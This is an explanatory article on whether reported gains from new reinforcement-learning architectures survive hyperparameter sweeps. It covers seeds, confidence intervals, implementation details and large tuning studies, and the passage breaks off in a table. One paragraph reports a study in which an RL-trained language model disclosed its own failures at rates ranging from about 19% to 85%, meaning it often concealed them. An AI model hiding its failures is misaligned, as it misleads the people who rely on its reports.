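# Hyperparameter sweeps and reinforcement-learning architectures: when reported gains survive

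## What is varied when a reinforcement-learning architecture is swept?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. It receives a numerical score for the results of its actions, rather than the right answers, and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks with many layers. Researchers often propose a new architecture, meaning a new structure for the network, and report that it scores higher than older ones. Some also run a sweep, training the same method with many different settings to find out whether the gain depends on one lucky choice.

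### The loop and the learning algorithms

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is what it acts on, such as a video game, a simulated robot, or a road network with traffic lights. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The return is the sum of rewards over one episode, which runs from a starting state to an end state. Researchers often discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so discounting favors the shorter route.

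A value function predicts returns. V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s), called the advantage, measures how much better action a is than the policy's usual behaviour.

Most of the experiments in this literature use one of a few learning algorithms:

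- DQN (deep Q-learning) trains a network to estimate Q for the best possible policy, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.
- Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) together with a value estimate (the critic), which makes the updates to the policy less noisy. A2C, or advantage actor-critic, is a plain version.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an actor-critic method that limits how far a single update can move the policy.

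Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, imposed that limit using the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. With a clipping value of 0.2, the training objective stops increasing once the ratio moves in the favourable direction above 1.2 or below 0.8.

### Three ingredients of one score

A reported return depends on the architecture, the learning algorithm and the configuration, which is the full set of hyperparameter values. A hyperparameter is a value that the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate or PPO's clipping value. To credit a gain to the architecture, a researcher has to keep the algorithm and configuration the same, or at least treat them fairly across architectures.

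The original PPO experiments show how easily these ingredients can be confused. Schulman and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. When they changed only the clipping value, the average score was 0.76 at 0.1, 0.82 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3. They also tried another way of restraining the policy, a penalty whose strength adapts during training, and its best setting scored 0.74. Clipping therefore beats the penalty at 0.2 but loses to it at 0.3, so the ranking of two algorithms can depend on a single hyperparameter value, though with three runs per task some of these gaps may be noise.

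In a separate test on 49 Atari games, Schulman and colleagues compared PPO, A2C and ACER using the same network architecture. A study of architectures has to vary the network and keep the algorithm the same. *SAINT* (Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a transformer policy for actions that consist of many simultaneous choices, such as the phases of several traffic lights. In the traffic experiments, this network and its two closest competitors used the same PPO code and hyperparameters. That isolates the effect of the architecture, but only at those hyperparameters, because a learning rate that suits one network may suit another badly.

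Architecture and configuration also overlap. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) counts network depth and the number of units per layer among the hyperparameters. It calls a method with every hyperparameter set a "fully-specified algorithm", and only such a method can produce a score. "A transformer policy" refers to a family of networks, and a sweep over its size and shape tests several members in the hope of learning something about all of them.

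### Blocks and heads

A transformer processes a list of vectors that all have the same length d, called the transformer's width. Each vector stands for a piece of text in a language model, but in a reinforcement-learning agent it may stand for a past observation, an object on the screen or one component of an action. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. The design is a stack of identical blocks, each with an attention layer, which mixes information between the vectors, followed by a feed-forward layer, which processes each vector separately.

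The attention layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For each vector, it takes the dot product of that vector's query with every key, divides by the square root of the key length, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. The vector's output is the weighted sum of all the values, which a fourth matrix then transforms. If all four matrices are d × d, the layer has 4d² parameters.

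A head is one such attention computation. In the standard design, h heads run in parallel and split the width d equally, so each works with queries, keys and values of length d/h. The layer joins their outputs end to end and applies the fourth matrix to the result. Each head's three matrices have 3 × d × (d/h) parameters, so h heads have 3d², and the fourth matrix adds d², for a total of 4d² regardless of the number of heads. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves that the amount of computation does not depend on h either. For n vectors, each head takes on the order of nd²/h operations to form its queries, keys and values and n²d/h to compare and combine them, so h heads together take on the order of nd² + n²d.

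This depends on the convention that each head's length is the total width divided by the number of heads, which PyTorch's widely used *MultiheadAttention* follows. If a researcher instead kept every head at length 64 in a network of width 64, eight heads would require about 131,000 attention parameters per block rather than about 16,000. The parameter count depends mainly on the product of head count and head length, as *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) points out for the queries and keys, and little on how that product is split.

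Blocks behave quite differently. The feed-forward layer normally expands each vector to length 4d and shrinks it back, which takes 8d² parameters. A whole block therefore has about 12d², the formula that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) use in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, leaving out small terms such as biases and normalization. For d = 64, d² is 4,096, and the counts come out like this:

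| Blocks | Attention parameters | Feed-forward parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 49,152 |
| 3 | 49,152 | 98,304 | 147,456 |
| 5 | 81,920 | 163,840 | 245,760 |

Every row holds for one, two, four or eight heads, with lengths of 64, 32, 16 and 8 respectively. Computation also rises with the number of blocks. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each input vector, plus a term for the comparisons between vectors. If the agent has only four vectors to compare, that term adds 512 operations per block to the roughly 98,000 from the parameters, so five blocks take almost exactly five times as much computation as one.

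The original translation experiments had the same asymmetry. Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads at constant computation and measured translation quality in BLEU points, where higher is better. One head scored 24.9, eight and sixteen heads both scored 25.8, and thirty-two heads scored 25.4. When they varied the depth, the parameter count changed too. The network with 2 layers had 36 million parameters and scored 23.7, the one with 4 had 50 million and scored 25.3, the one with 6 had 65 million and scored 25.8, and the one with 8 had 80 million and scored 25.5.

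In a block-by-head grid, changing the number of heads changes how the network divides a fixed number of parameters, while adding blocks increases that number. At width 64, eight heads allow eight separate patterns of attention, but each pattern depends on comparisons between vectors of only eight numbers. If an agent with five blocks beats an agent with one, the cause may be the longer chain of processing steps or the fivefold increase in parameters, and the grid does not separate the two effects. Flat scores across different numbers of heads are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because the size of the network never changed.

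Kaplan and colleagues separated the effects of depth and size in language models by narrowing the networks as they deepened them, which kept the number of parameters constant. To keep 49,152 parameters, a network with three blocks would need a width of about 37 and one with five blocks a width of about 29. The loss in those language models varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. But one cannot assume that shape matters as little in reinforcement learning, because the language models learned from a fixed collection of text and a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data.

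### Grids, random draws and one change at a time

A grid search picks a few values for each hyperparameter and trains every combination. Landers and colleagues combined three block counts with four head counts, making twelve configurations. A full grid exposes interactions between hyperparameters. For example, eight heads might help a deep network and hurt a shallow one. Patterson and colleagues give the total number of training runs as N × H, where N is the number of runs per configuration and H is the number of configurations. Twelve configurations with five runs each take 60 training runs, and adding four learning rates to the grid raises the total to 240.

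One-at-a-time variation needs fewer configurations, six instead of twelve for the same values. The researcher starts from a central configuration, say three blocks and four heads, and changes one value while holding the others fixed. This gives a clear curve for each hyperparameter, but each curve holds only near the starting configuration, and the method doesn't show how hyperparameters interact.

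Random search draws each configuration at random from chosen ranges. The researcher decides how many configurations to draw, regardless of how many hyperparameters there are. A dozen draws can try a dozen different learning rates, where a grid might try three. Patterson and colleagues describe a trade-off between studying a few hyperparameters systematically and studying the whole space in much less detail.

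All three methods depend on the ranges chosen. A sweep whose best score is at the edge of its range has not established the best value. For example, if a sweep over depths of one, three and five blocks scores best at five, seven might do better still.

### Seeds and error bars

Two runs of the same configuration with different seeds rarely end with the same return. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so changing it changes the network's initial weights, the actions the agent tries and any chance events in the environment. Researchers therefore train each configuration with several seeds and report the mean return and one of several measures of spread, which are not interchangeable.

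Suppose three seeds give returns of 90, 100 and 110, with a mean of 100. The standard deviation describes how far single runs typically lie from the mean. It is the square root of the summed squared deviations over the number of runs minus one, here √((100 + 0 + 100)/2) = 10. The standard error describes the uncertainty of the mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 10/√3, or about 5.8. With more runs, the standard error shrinks towards zero, while the standard deviation approaches the method's true spread.

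A 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the mean by the standard error times a factor that depends on the number of runs. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the true mean. For three runs, Patterson and colleagues give the factor as 4.303, so a mean of 100 with a standard deviation of 10 has an interval from about 75 to 125. With ten runs and the same mean and standard deviation, the factor is 2.262 and the interval runs from about 93 to 107. A competitor's true mean of 85 would fall inside the three-run interval but well outside the ten-run interval. If a table reports only "100 ± 10", the 10 could be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval, and the reader has to find out which before comparing results.

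The factor also relies on returns roughly following a bell curve, and they often do not. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, a simple task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The average return was about −425, but the most common return was about −450, and a smaller group of agents scored near −250.

### The question in its exact form

With these terms one can say what a claim of robustness has to specify. Let R(A, c, e) be the true mean return of architecture A under configuration c on task e. A new architecture stays ahead across a sweep if

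R(new, c, e) > R(b, c_b, e)

for every configuration c in the sweep, every task e in the test set and every baseline b, meaning every older or simpler method in the comparison. The question is therefore: over which configurations, tasks and baselines does the new architecture stay ahead? The baseline's own configuration, c_b, belongs in the answer as well, since the authors may have tuned it with care, taken it from an earlier paper or copied it from the new method. And a sweep over blocks and heads covers just those two hyperparameters. The learning rate, the clipping value and the width d stay wherever the authors first set them.

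## Why are deep reinforcement-learning results hard to reproduce?

Two researchers can run the same learning algorithm on the same task and get returns that differ by a factor of two. Part of the difference is due to chance, and the rest comes from hyperparameters and from lines of code that papers often leave out. Both kinds of variation tend to be larger in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples.

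### How small differences grow

A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data, so a tiny early difference between two runs can grow. Suppose the runs differ only in the last decimal place of one weight. Eventually two actions have almost equal estimated values, and the runs choose different ones. The agents then reach different states and receive different rewards, so their networks train on different data and become less alike. One agent may find a large reward early and learn to seek it, while the other never finds it.

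Fixing the seed does not fully prevent this. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) measured the effect in a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The experimenters kept the seed and the overall batch fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch into smaller pieces. Across six ways of dividing it, the rate at which the trained model disclosed its failures ranged from 0.186 to 0.848, while the share of problems it solved stayed between 0.327 and 0.463. Five repeats of one division matched to the last bit, so hidden randomness was not the cause. Disclosure rates could also diverge late in training, when the experimenters restored one model saved at step 150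 and varied only the randomness of its later attempts.

The second mechanism is bootstrapping, in which the agent computes its learning targets from its own estimates. It moves V(s), its estimate for state s, towards r + γV(s′), the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If V(s′) is 10 too high and γ is 0.99, the target for s is 9.9 too high, and most of that error then passes to the state before s. DQN adds an upward bias because it uses the highest estimate among the available actions. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The higher estimate is 12 three times out of four, so it averages 11.

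New data can correct such errors, but the errors also affect which data the agent collects. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two conditions that worsen the problem. Many updates per step of new experience can make value estimates diverge, and a highly random policy can lead the actor to rely on the critic's estimates for actions the agent has rarely tried.

### Averages that no run achieves

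These mechanisms often produce runs that either succeed or fail, with little in between. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents on each of 59 simulated control tasks, once with PPO and once with SAC (soft actor-critic), a method that rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. Only about 32% of the resulting sets of scores were compatible with a bell curve. The others were skewed or had two peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed, and a band of one standard deviation around the mean excluded all the failures.

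If 30% of training runs fail, the chance that three runs all succeed is 34% (0.7³), and the chance that five all succeed is 17%. About a third of researchers who trained three agents would therefore report that the method is reliable.

Tanaka and Mahmood measured the spread between runs as the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile, as a percentage of the possible range of scores. It was at most 5% in their supervised-learning experiments, but on 21 control tasks it averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, which also learns a model of its environment. The comparison is rough because accuracy and return are measured on different scales, but the gap is wide. Architecture can also change the spread. Normalizing the signals inside the network narrowed it for PPO and mostly left it unchanged or wider for SAC, at least with the default hyperparameters.

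Separate clusters of scores also appear in other recent work. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) plots 50 runs of one Q-learning variant on a simulated gene-therapy task. The returns form a dense low group and a broad higher range, which a mean over all 50 would hide. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite reinforcement-learning algorithms and published the return for each seed. On a robot task of picking up and placing an object, one rewritten program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 across three seeds. The mean is about 965, but no run scored close to that. On Mountain Car, each run of another program either reached the goal, with a return of very roughly −130, or failed, with a return of exactly −200. The program's mean return was −178.6 over three runs and −144.9 over ten.

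### The 2017 experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) first led many researchers to take the problem seriously. Henderson and colleagues changed one setting at a time in several popular algorithms and trained five agents for each setting. Their main tasks included Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

PPO's default networks had two layers of 64 units with the tanh activation function, which keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1. Henderson and colleagues also tried ReLU, which replaces negative outputs with zero, and a larger network with layers of 400 and 300 units. The table gives the mean return and its standard error.

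| Change to PPO | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 2,790 ± 62 | 2,201 ± 323 |
| Larger policy network | 61 ± 33 | −1,180 ± 444 |
| ReLU in the policy network | 2,695 ± 86 | 2,971 ± 364 |
| ReLU in the value network | 2,687 ± 144 | 1,288 ± 12 |

On HalfCheetah, ReLU appeared to help in one network and hurt in the other, and on Hopper it made little difference. The larger policy network performed very poorly on both tasks, but this does not establish that large networks are bad for PPO. Each update moved the larger network's policy about 33 times as far as the smaller one's, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. Henderson and colleagues suggested that the larger network might need a different clipping value or learning rate.

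Reward scaling, which multiplies every reward by a constant before training, also had uneven effects. In HalfCheetah tests of DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions that learns from stored experience, multipliers below 0.01 stopped the agent from learning. Layer normalization, an architectural choice that rescales the signals inside the network, changed the effect of reward scaling, a setting that many papers barely mention.

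The choice of implementation mattered as much as any of these factors. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, on HalfCheetah with the same network and nominally the same hyperparameters. The original code scored 1,939, a second version 834 and a third 205.

Henderson and colleagues' best-known demonstration varied only the random seed. They trained ten TRPO agents on HalfCheetah with one configuration, split them into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016. However, ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and Henderson and colleagues do not state how they chose theirs. The demonstration shows that results from five runs can be badly misleading, but it does not show how often this happens.

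The ranking of two methods could also reverse from one task to another, so a paper that tested only one task could have found either one better. On HalfCheetah, DDPG averaged 5,037 and TRPO averaged 1,255, but on Hopper, DDPG averaged 1,632 and TRPO averaged 2,965.

### Benchmarks that rest on a handful of runs

Testing on dozens of tasks guards against that last problem, but it requires a lot of computation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that five runs on each of some 50 Atari games took more than 1,000 days of GPU time under the standard procedure. Most papers therefore reported three to ten runs per task and a single summary number with no measure of uncertainty.

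Agarwal and colleagues tested the reliability of scores on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent gets only two to three hours of play. They ran five published algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100, treating each set as a separate study. The median score across games varied so much between sets that a reliable comparison needed roughly 50 to 100 runs. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For one algorithm, SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, while SPR's advantage over a competitor was 0.08.

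Several published rankings weakened or reversed:

- The published scores put OTR ahead of another method, DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be the better one.
- CURL's published score also beat DER's, but its authors had used a scoring procedure based on maximum scores, where others averaged the scores at the end of training. Under CURL's procedure, DER scored far above CURL, and the evidence strongly favoured DER.
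- On six robot-control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had claimed to beat.
- On Procgen, a set of 16 games with varying levels, a method called UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating an older method, PLR, that its authors had claimed to improve on. Several other claimed improvements had a 50–70% chance of holding.

These reanalyses do not establish that the newer methods were useless. For many of them, the published runs were too few to tell.

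Most groups can't run every algorithm 100 times, so Agarwal and colleagues proposed a summary that makes better use of a few runs, the interquartile mean. It pools the scores from all runs and games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and ten runs there are 260 scores, so it drops 65 at each end and averages the remaining 130. The ordinary mean can depend on one game with an enormous score, and the median can stay the same even if an agent scores zero on nearly half of the games.

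They paired the interquartile mean with a bootstrap interval, a statistical method unrelated to the bootstrapping of value targets. A computer draws ten runs at random from each game's ten, allowing repeats, and computes the interquartile mean over all games. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. In their tests, the intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

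This has become a common way to report results, but it has limits. Tanaka and Mahmood point out that such an interval, like a standard error, does not measure how much single runs vary. An interquartile mean can also omit every failure if failures make up less than a quarter of the scores. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), Castro, one of Agarwal's co-authors, recommends focusing less on aggregate scores and more on individual games. In that paper's examples, the ranking of DQN and Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, changes with the subset of Atari games being averaged.

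### The code beneath the algorithm

Statistics that account for chance cannot reveal that two programs with the same name work differently. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, examined the claim that PPO beats TRPO because of PPO's clipping rule. They found nine further details in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For instance, the code rescales rewards, normalizes observations, sets the initial weights in a particular way and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training.

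Engstrom and colleagues removed these details from PPO and added them to TRPO, then tuned each version. Each mean below comes from at least 80 agents.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Most of PPO's apparent advantage over TRPO came from implementation details in its code rather than from the algorithm. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, standard PPO, which includes these details, scores 501 higher than plain TRPO, which lacks them. PPO's lead falls to 242 when both methods have the details, and TRPO leads by 56 when neither does. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beats standard PPO by 224.

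Engstrom and colleagues also switched off PPO's clipping. Without it, PPO did about as well on Humanoid, but on Walker2d it scored 2,867 (interval 2,701 to 3,024), well below full PPO's interval of 3,157 to 3,426. The version without clipping also had a tuning advantage, because they searched for its best combination of code details and gave standard PPO the usual one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes performance without clipping as indistinguishable from full PPO.

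Well-maintained software libraries have not removed the problem. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran PPO from five popular libraries on 56 Atari games with matched hyperparameters. Three libraries beat a human tester in half of their runs, while the other two did so in fewer than 15%. Even the three better-performing libraries differed significantly on nine games. Two or three such differences would appear by chance in 56 tests at the usual 5% threshold, but some arose because one library let episodes run longer than the other two did. On Atlantis, that library scored about 2.09 million, compared with 0.88 and 0.95 million for the others, and its score fell to 0.85 million once Hundal and colleagues set the same limit. This correction removed the significant differences on three of the nine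 games.

Hundal and colleagues also repeated part of an earlier DDPG study on HalfCheetah using another library's code. The original study found that a network with layers of 400 and 300 units outperformed two smaller ones, but in the repeat, a network with two layers of 100 units did just as well. The repeat also failed to reproduce a finding about reward scaling, though it did reproduce one about batch size. Five runs per setting on a single task are weak evidence that the two networks perform equally well, but they are enough to cast doubt on an architectural finding from one codebase.

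Castro traces many such differences to the gap between an algorithm's mathematical description and the program that runs it. In the description, an agent observes a state and acts, but the usual Atari software also repeats each action for four frames, gives the agent a stack of four processed images and clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so the agent cannot tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. Some libraries, including Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL, end the episode by default when the player loses a life, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. In Castro's tests with DQN, changing this setting, the number of repeated frames or the number of stacked frames could substantially change performance.

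How a program handles the end of an episode matters because bootstrapped targets include the estimated value of the next state. An agent that earns 1 per step indefinitely, with γ = 0.99, is in a state worth 100. If a time limit interrupts it, the correct target is still 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A program that treats the interruption as a true ending replaces the next state's value with zero, and the target becomes 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls this distinction between interruptions and true endings the most consequential implementation detail.

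Li and colleagues recently used two implementations of the same algorithm, SAC, as starting points for a language model to improve. On HalfCheetah, their own program scored 5,094 and CleanRL's scored 11,002. Both ran for a million steps with the same three seeds, and Li and colleagues state that the network capacity and hyperparameters were identical. Seed noise is unlikely to explain the gap, since the standard deviations were 209 and 92. The architectures may still have differed, because their own program used layer normalization, which can differ between networks of equal capacity. The gap was also unusually large for the Gymnasium tasks in their study, and on Hopper their own program scored slightly higher. The apparent gain from the language model's changes depended on the starting program, with the weaker one's score rising by 78% and the stronger one's by 0.6%. The improved weak program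 still scored below the unmodified strong one.

### Why more seeds are not enough

Running more seeds reduces the uncertainty about one configuration in one codebase. It doesn't show how nearby configurations perform, and a claim about an architecture usually covers many configurations.

A simple model makes the difference concrete. Suppose a researcher draws H configurations at random from a range of interest and runs each with N seeds. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the true mean return across configurations, and σ_s the standard deviation across seeds. The standard error of the architecture's average return over the range is then

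√(σ_c²/H + σ_s²/(HN)).

Suppose the standard deviation is 300 both between configurations and between seeds, and the budget is 60 runs. Running one configuration with 60 seeds gives a standard error of about 302, nearly all of it from the choice of configuration. Running twelve configurations with five seeds each gives about 95. Only adding configurations reduces the error from the choice of configuration, so the standard error of the first design stays above 300 however many seeds it uses. The formula assumes configurations are drawn at random, so it applies only loosely to a hand-picked grid, but a grid also has the advantage of testing more than one configuration.

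Sixty configurations with one seed each would be even better for the average, at about 55, but the researcher couldn't tell a good configuration from a lucky run, which matters when picking the best one. Li and colleagues saw this when they retrained their winning PPO and DQN programs. On seven of nine tasks, the retrained program scored lower than it had during selection.

A sweep also has to include the settings that interact with the architecture. When PPO failed with a larger policy network, a hundred more seeds would only have measured the failure more precisely. Finding out whether the network or its settings caused the failure would have required a sweep over the clipping value and the learning rate.

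## How much depends on the configuration, and do good configurations carry over?

The standard-error calculation for 60 runs assumed that returns vary as much between configurations as between seeds. Measuring the actual ratio requires testing many configurations on many tasks, which few groups have the computing power to do. Three studies on this scale cover learning from recorded data, learning from the current policy's own experience, and estimating Q on Atari games.

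### Configurations against seeds

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) studies offline learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Omi and colleagues used almost a million hours of GPU time to train 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. Half of the datasets come from continuous control tasks, such as simulated robots, robot hands and mazes, and half from Atari games. All ten algorithms ran on the control tasks, and five also ran on Atari. They tried about 200 configurations for most combinations of algorithm and dataset, with one training run per configuration. They rescaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the average recorded episode scores 1.

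To measure variation due to chance, they trained one strong configuration for each combination, at the 95th percentile of its sweep, with five seeds. Scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of 731 combinations, or 83% after they removed outlying configurations.

Two features of this comparison raise the figure. First, each configuration ran only once, so the spread across configurations includes seed noise. Even if hyperparameters had no effect and the noise followed a bell curve, the spread across configurations would be larger in about 59% of combinations, because a standard deviation computed from five runs is usually below the true value. Second, Omi and colleagues express spread as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. A sweep with many poor configurations has a low mean, which raises that ratio. Still, 92% is far above 59%,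 so the choice of hyperparameters usually matters more than luck over ranges as wide as these. Learning rates, for instance, mostly ran from 0.00001 to 0.01.

The spread within the top quarter of configurations was about the same as the spread across seeds. Selecting the top quarter by score narrows the spread by itself, since the top quarter of normally distributed noise has only about half the standard deviation of the whole. Even so, a researcher with one run of each good configuration can't tell which is best.

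In a small sweep on one task, authors usually build the grid around settings they have already tuned, so all twelve configurations may lie in the good region. Even a method that fails over most of the wider range would probably score similarly across such a grid.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) found that good configurations differed more in an older study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* They studied on-policy methods such as PPO, which update the agent's policy using experience that the current policy has just gathered. They built more than 50 design choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks. Agents learned little or nothing when every choice was drawn at random, so the researchers varied one group of related choices at a time, along with the learning rate, and kept the rest close to a standard PPO configuration.

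For the architecture group, Andrychowicz and colleagues drew 4,000 configurations per task, trained each with three seeds and kept the median score. They scored each run by its average return over the whole of training, which favours agents that learn quickly. On HalfCheetah, the configuration at the 90th percentile scored 1,513, the one at the 99th scored 3,031, and the best scored 4,358. The best score is partly luck, because it is the maximum of 4,000 noisy scores, but the 99th percentile is still twice the 90th. On Hopper the range was narrower, from 1,133 at the 90th percentile to 1,875 for the best.

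### How many configurations a comparison needs

In a sweep, finding a good policy and ranking methods reliably can take different numbers of trials. For both goals, Omi and colleagues measured how quickly smaller searches approached the results of the full sweep.

They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten methods make 45 pairs, so if two rankings agree on 36 and disagree on nine, τ is (36 − 9)/45 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

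On the control tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials. The ranking of algorithms approached its final order more slowly, so a search could find strong policies well before it gave a stable comparison. On Atari, by contrast, agreement with the final ranking rose sharply within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising throughout the search. Agreement probably rose quickly partly because Atari had only five algorithms and one of them, BCQ, scored far below the others, which fixes the order of four of the ten pairs.

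Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, well above the twelve in a twelve-configuration grid. Twelve configurations drawn at random have a 46% chance of including at least one from the top 5%, compared with 92% for fifty. A hand-built grid may do better because it starts from sensible settings, but it covers only the hyperparameters on its axes.

Tuning can also change which method appears better. Omi and colleagues ran five published algorithms with the original code, following the original tuning advice or using the published settings for the most similar dataset. They compared the results with their own tuned versions on 49 shared datasets. Two of the algorithms were BCQ, which keeps the agent close to actions in the recorded data, and IQL, which avoids estimating the value of actions outside the data. BCQ ranked above IQL with the published settings and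 below it after tuning.

The reversal held for both summary scores that Omi and colleagues used, the interquartile mean and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below a score of 1. They attribute the reversal to tuning, but their tuned versions also ran on different code, and the Atari comparison of five PPO libraries showed how much a change of code can matter. They checked for this problem with one algorithm, CQL, and found that the original code performed about as well as their tuned version.

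Sweeping only the new method would not have revealed such a reversal. If a paper had introduced IQL and swept only its hyperparameters, readers would still not know how a tuned BCQ compared. Comparing the methods requires tuning both with similar search budgets.

### How much comes from the architecture

Omi and colleagues compared whole methods, which differ in their training objectives, data and form of output as well as in their networks, so the rankings do not establish whether a transformer is better or worse than a plain network. The best method overall on the control tasks was ACT, a transformer that learns to copy recorded behaviour by predicting short sequences of actions. On Atari the best was BCP, a simple network that copies only the better episodes. Its interquartile mean was 0.99, compared with 0.84 for Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from past experience and a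 desired return. Isolating the effect of architecture would require putting both networks into the same method and tuning each.

The sweep of Decision Transformer does offer evidence about blocks and heads. It varied the number of heads (one, two or four), the number of layers (two to five) and eight other hyperparameters. For each Atari game, Omi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each hyperparameter and the score. The table gives each hyperparameter's median share of the total correlation across games, then its median absolute correlation.

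| Hyperparameter | Median share | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 31.2% | 0.465 |
| Hidden units | 12.5% | 0.191 |
| Dropout | 9.6% | 0.143 |
| Context size | 8.3% | 0.113 |
| Heads | 7.3% | 0.101 |
| Layers | 7.8% | 0.092 |

With 200 independent trials, chance alone would produce a median correlation of roughly 0.05, so the correlations for heads and layers are only about twice the noise level. On the control tasks, the number of hidden units had the strongest association with Decision Transformer's score. A grid over blocks and heads usually fixes the learning rate and the width, so it can show little change in score while the hyperparameters with the largest effects remain untested.

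These rank correlations detect only a steady rise or fall in performance as a hyperparameter increases. If two heads worked best and one and four were equally bad, the correlation would be close to zero. Each correlation also covers only one hyperparameter, so it would miss interactions between heads and layers. The low correlations for heads and layers make a large, steady effect unlikely over these ranges, but they do not rule out other kinds of effects.

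Andrychowicz and colleagues tested architecture more directly, though with plain networks rather than transformers. They varied width from 16 to 512 units and depth across one, two, four and eight layers, separately for the policy and value networks. Several of their findings bear on how to design a sweep:

- Separate policy and value networks did better than a shared one on four of the five tasks. They therefore repeated the experiment with separate networks only.
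- The best policy width depended on the task, and a width that was too small or too large could reduce scores considerably. Wide value networks did no apparent harm.
- On HalfCheetah, the best results came from 16 to 32 units per layer in the policy network and 256 in the value network. A sweep that gave both networks the same width would have missed this combination.
- Two hidden layers worked well for both networks on every task.
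- Of six activation functions, tanh did best and ReLU did worst. Henderson and colleagues had found that ReLU in the policy network appeared to help on HalfCheetah, but they changed it alone and kept the other settings at their defaults.

Starting the last layer of the policy network with smaller weights had a larger effect than many of these, though papers seldom mention this detail. It raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. With smaller weights, the agent's first actions depend little on what it observes. A new architecture that uses different starting weights from the baseline could beat it for that reason alone, and a sweep over depth and width would not show that the weights were the cause.

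Settings outside the architecture can also limit what any architecture achieves. The table compares the best score in the architecture experiment with the best scores in two other experiments, which used the standard network and varied other choices.

| Task | Architecture | Normalization and clipping | Training setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,112 | 3,333 | 3,563 |
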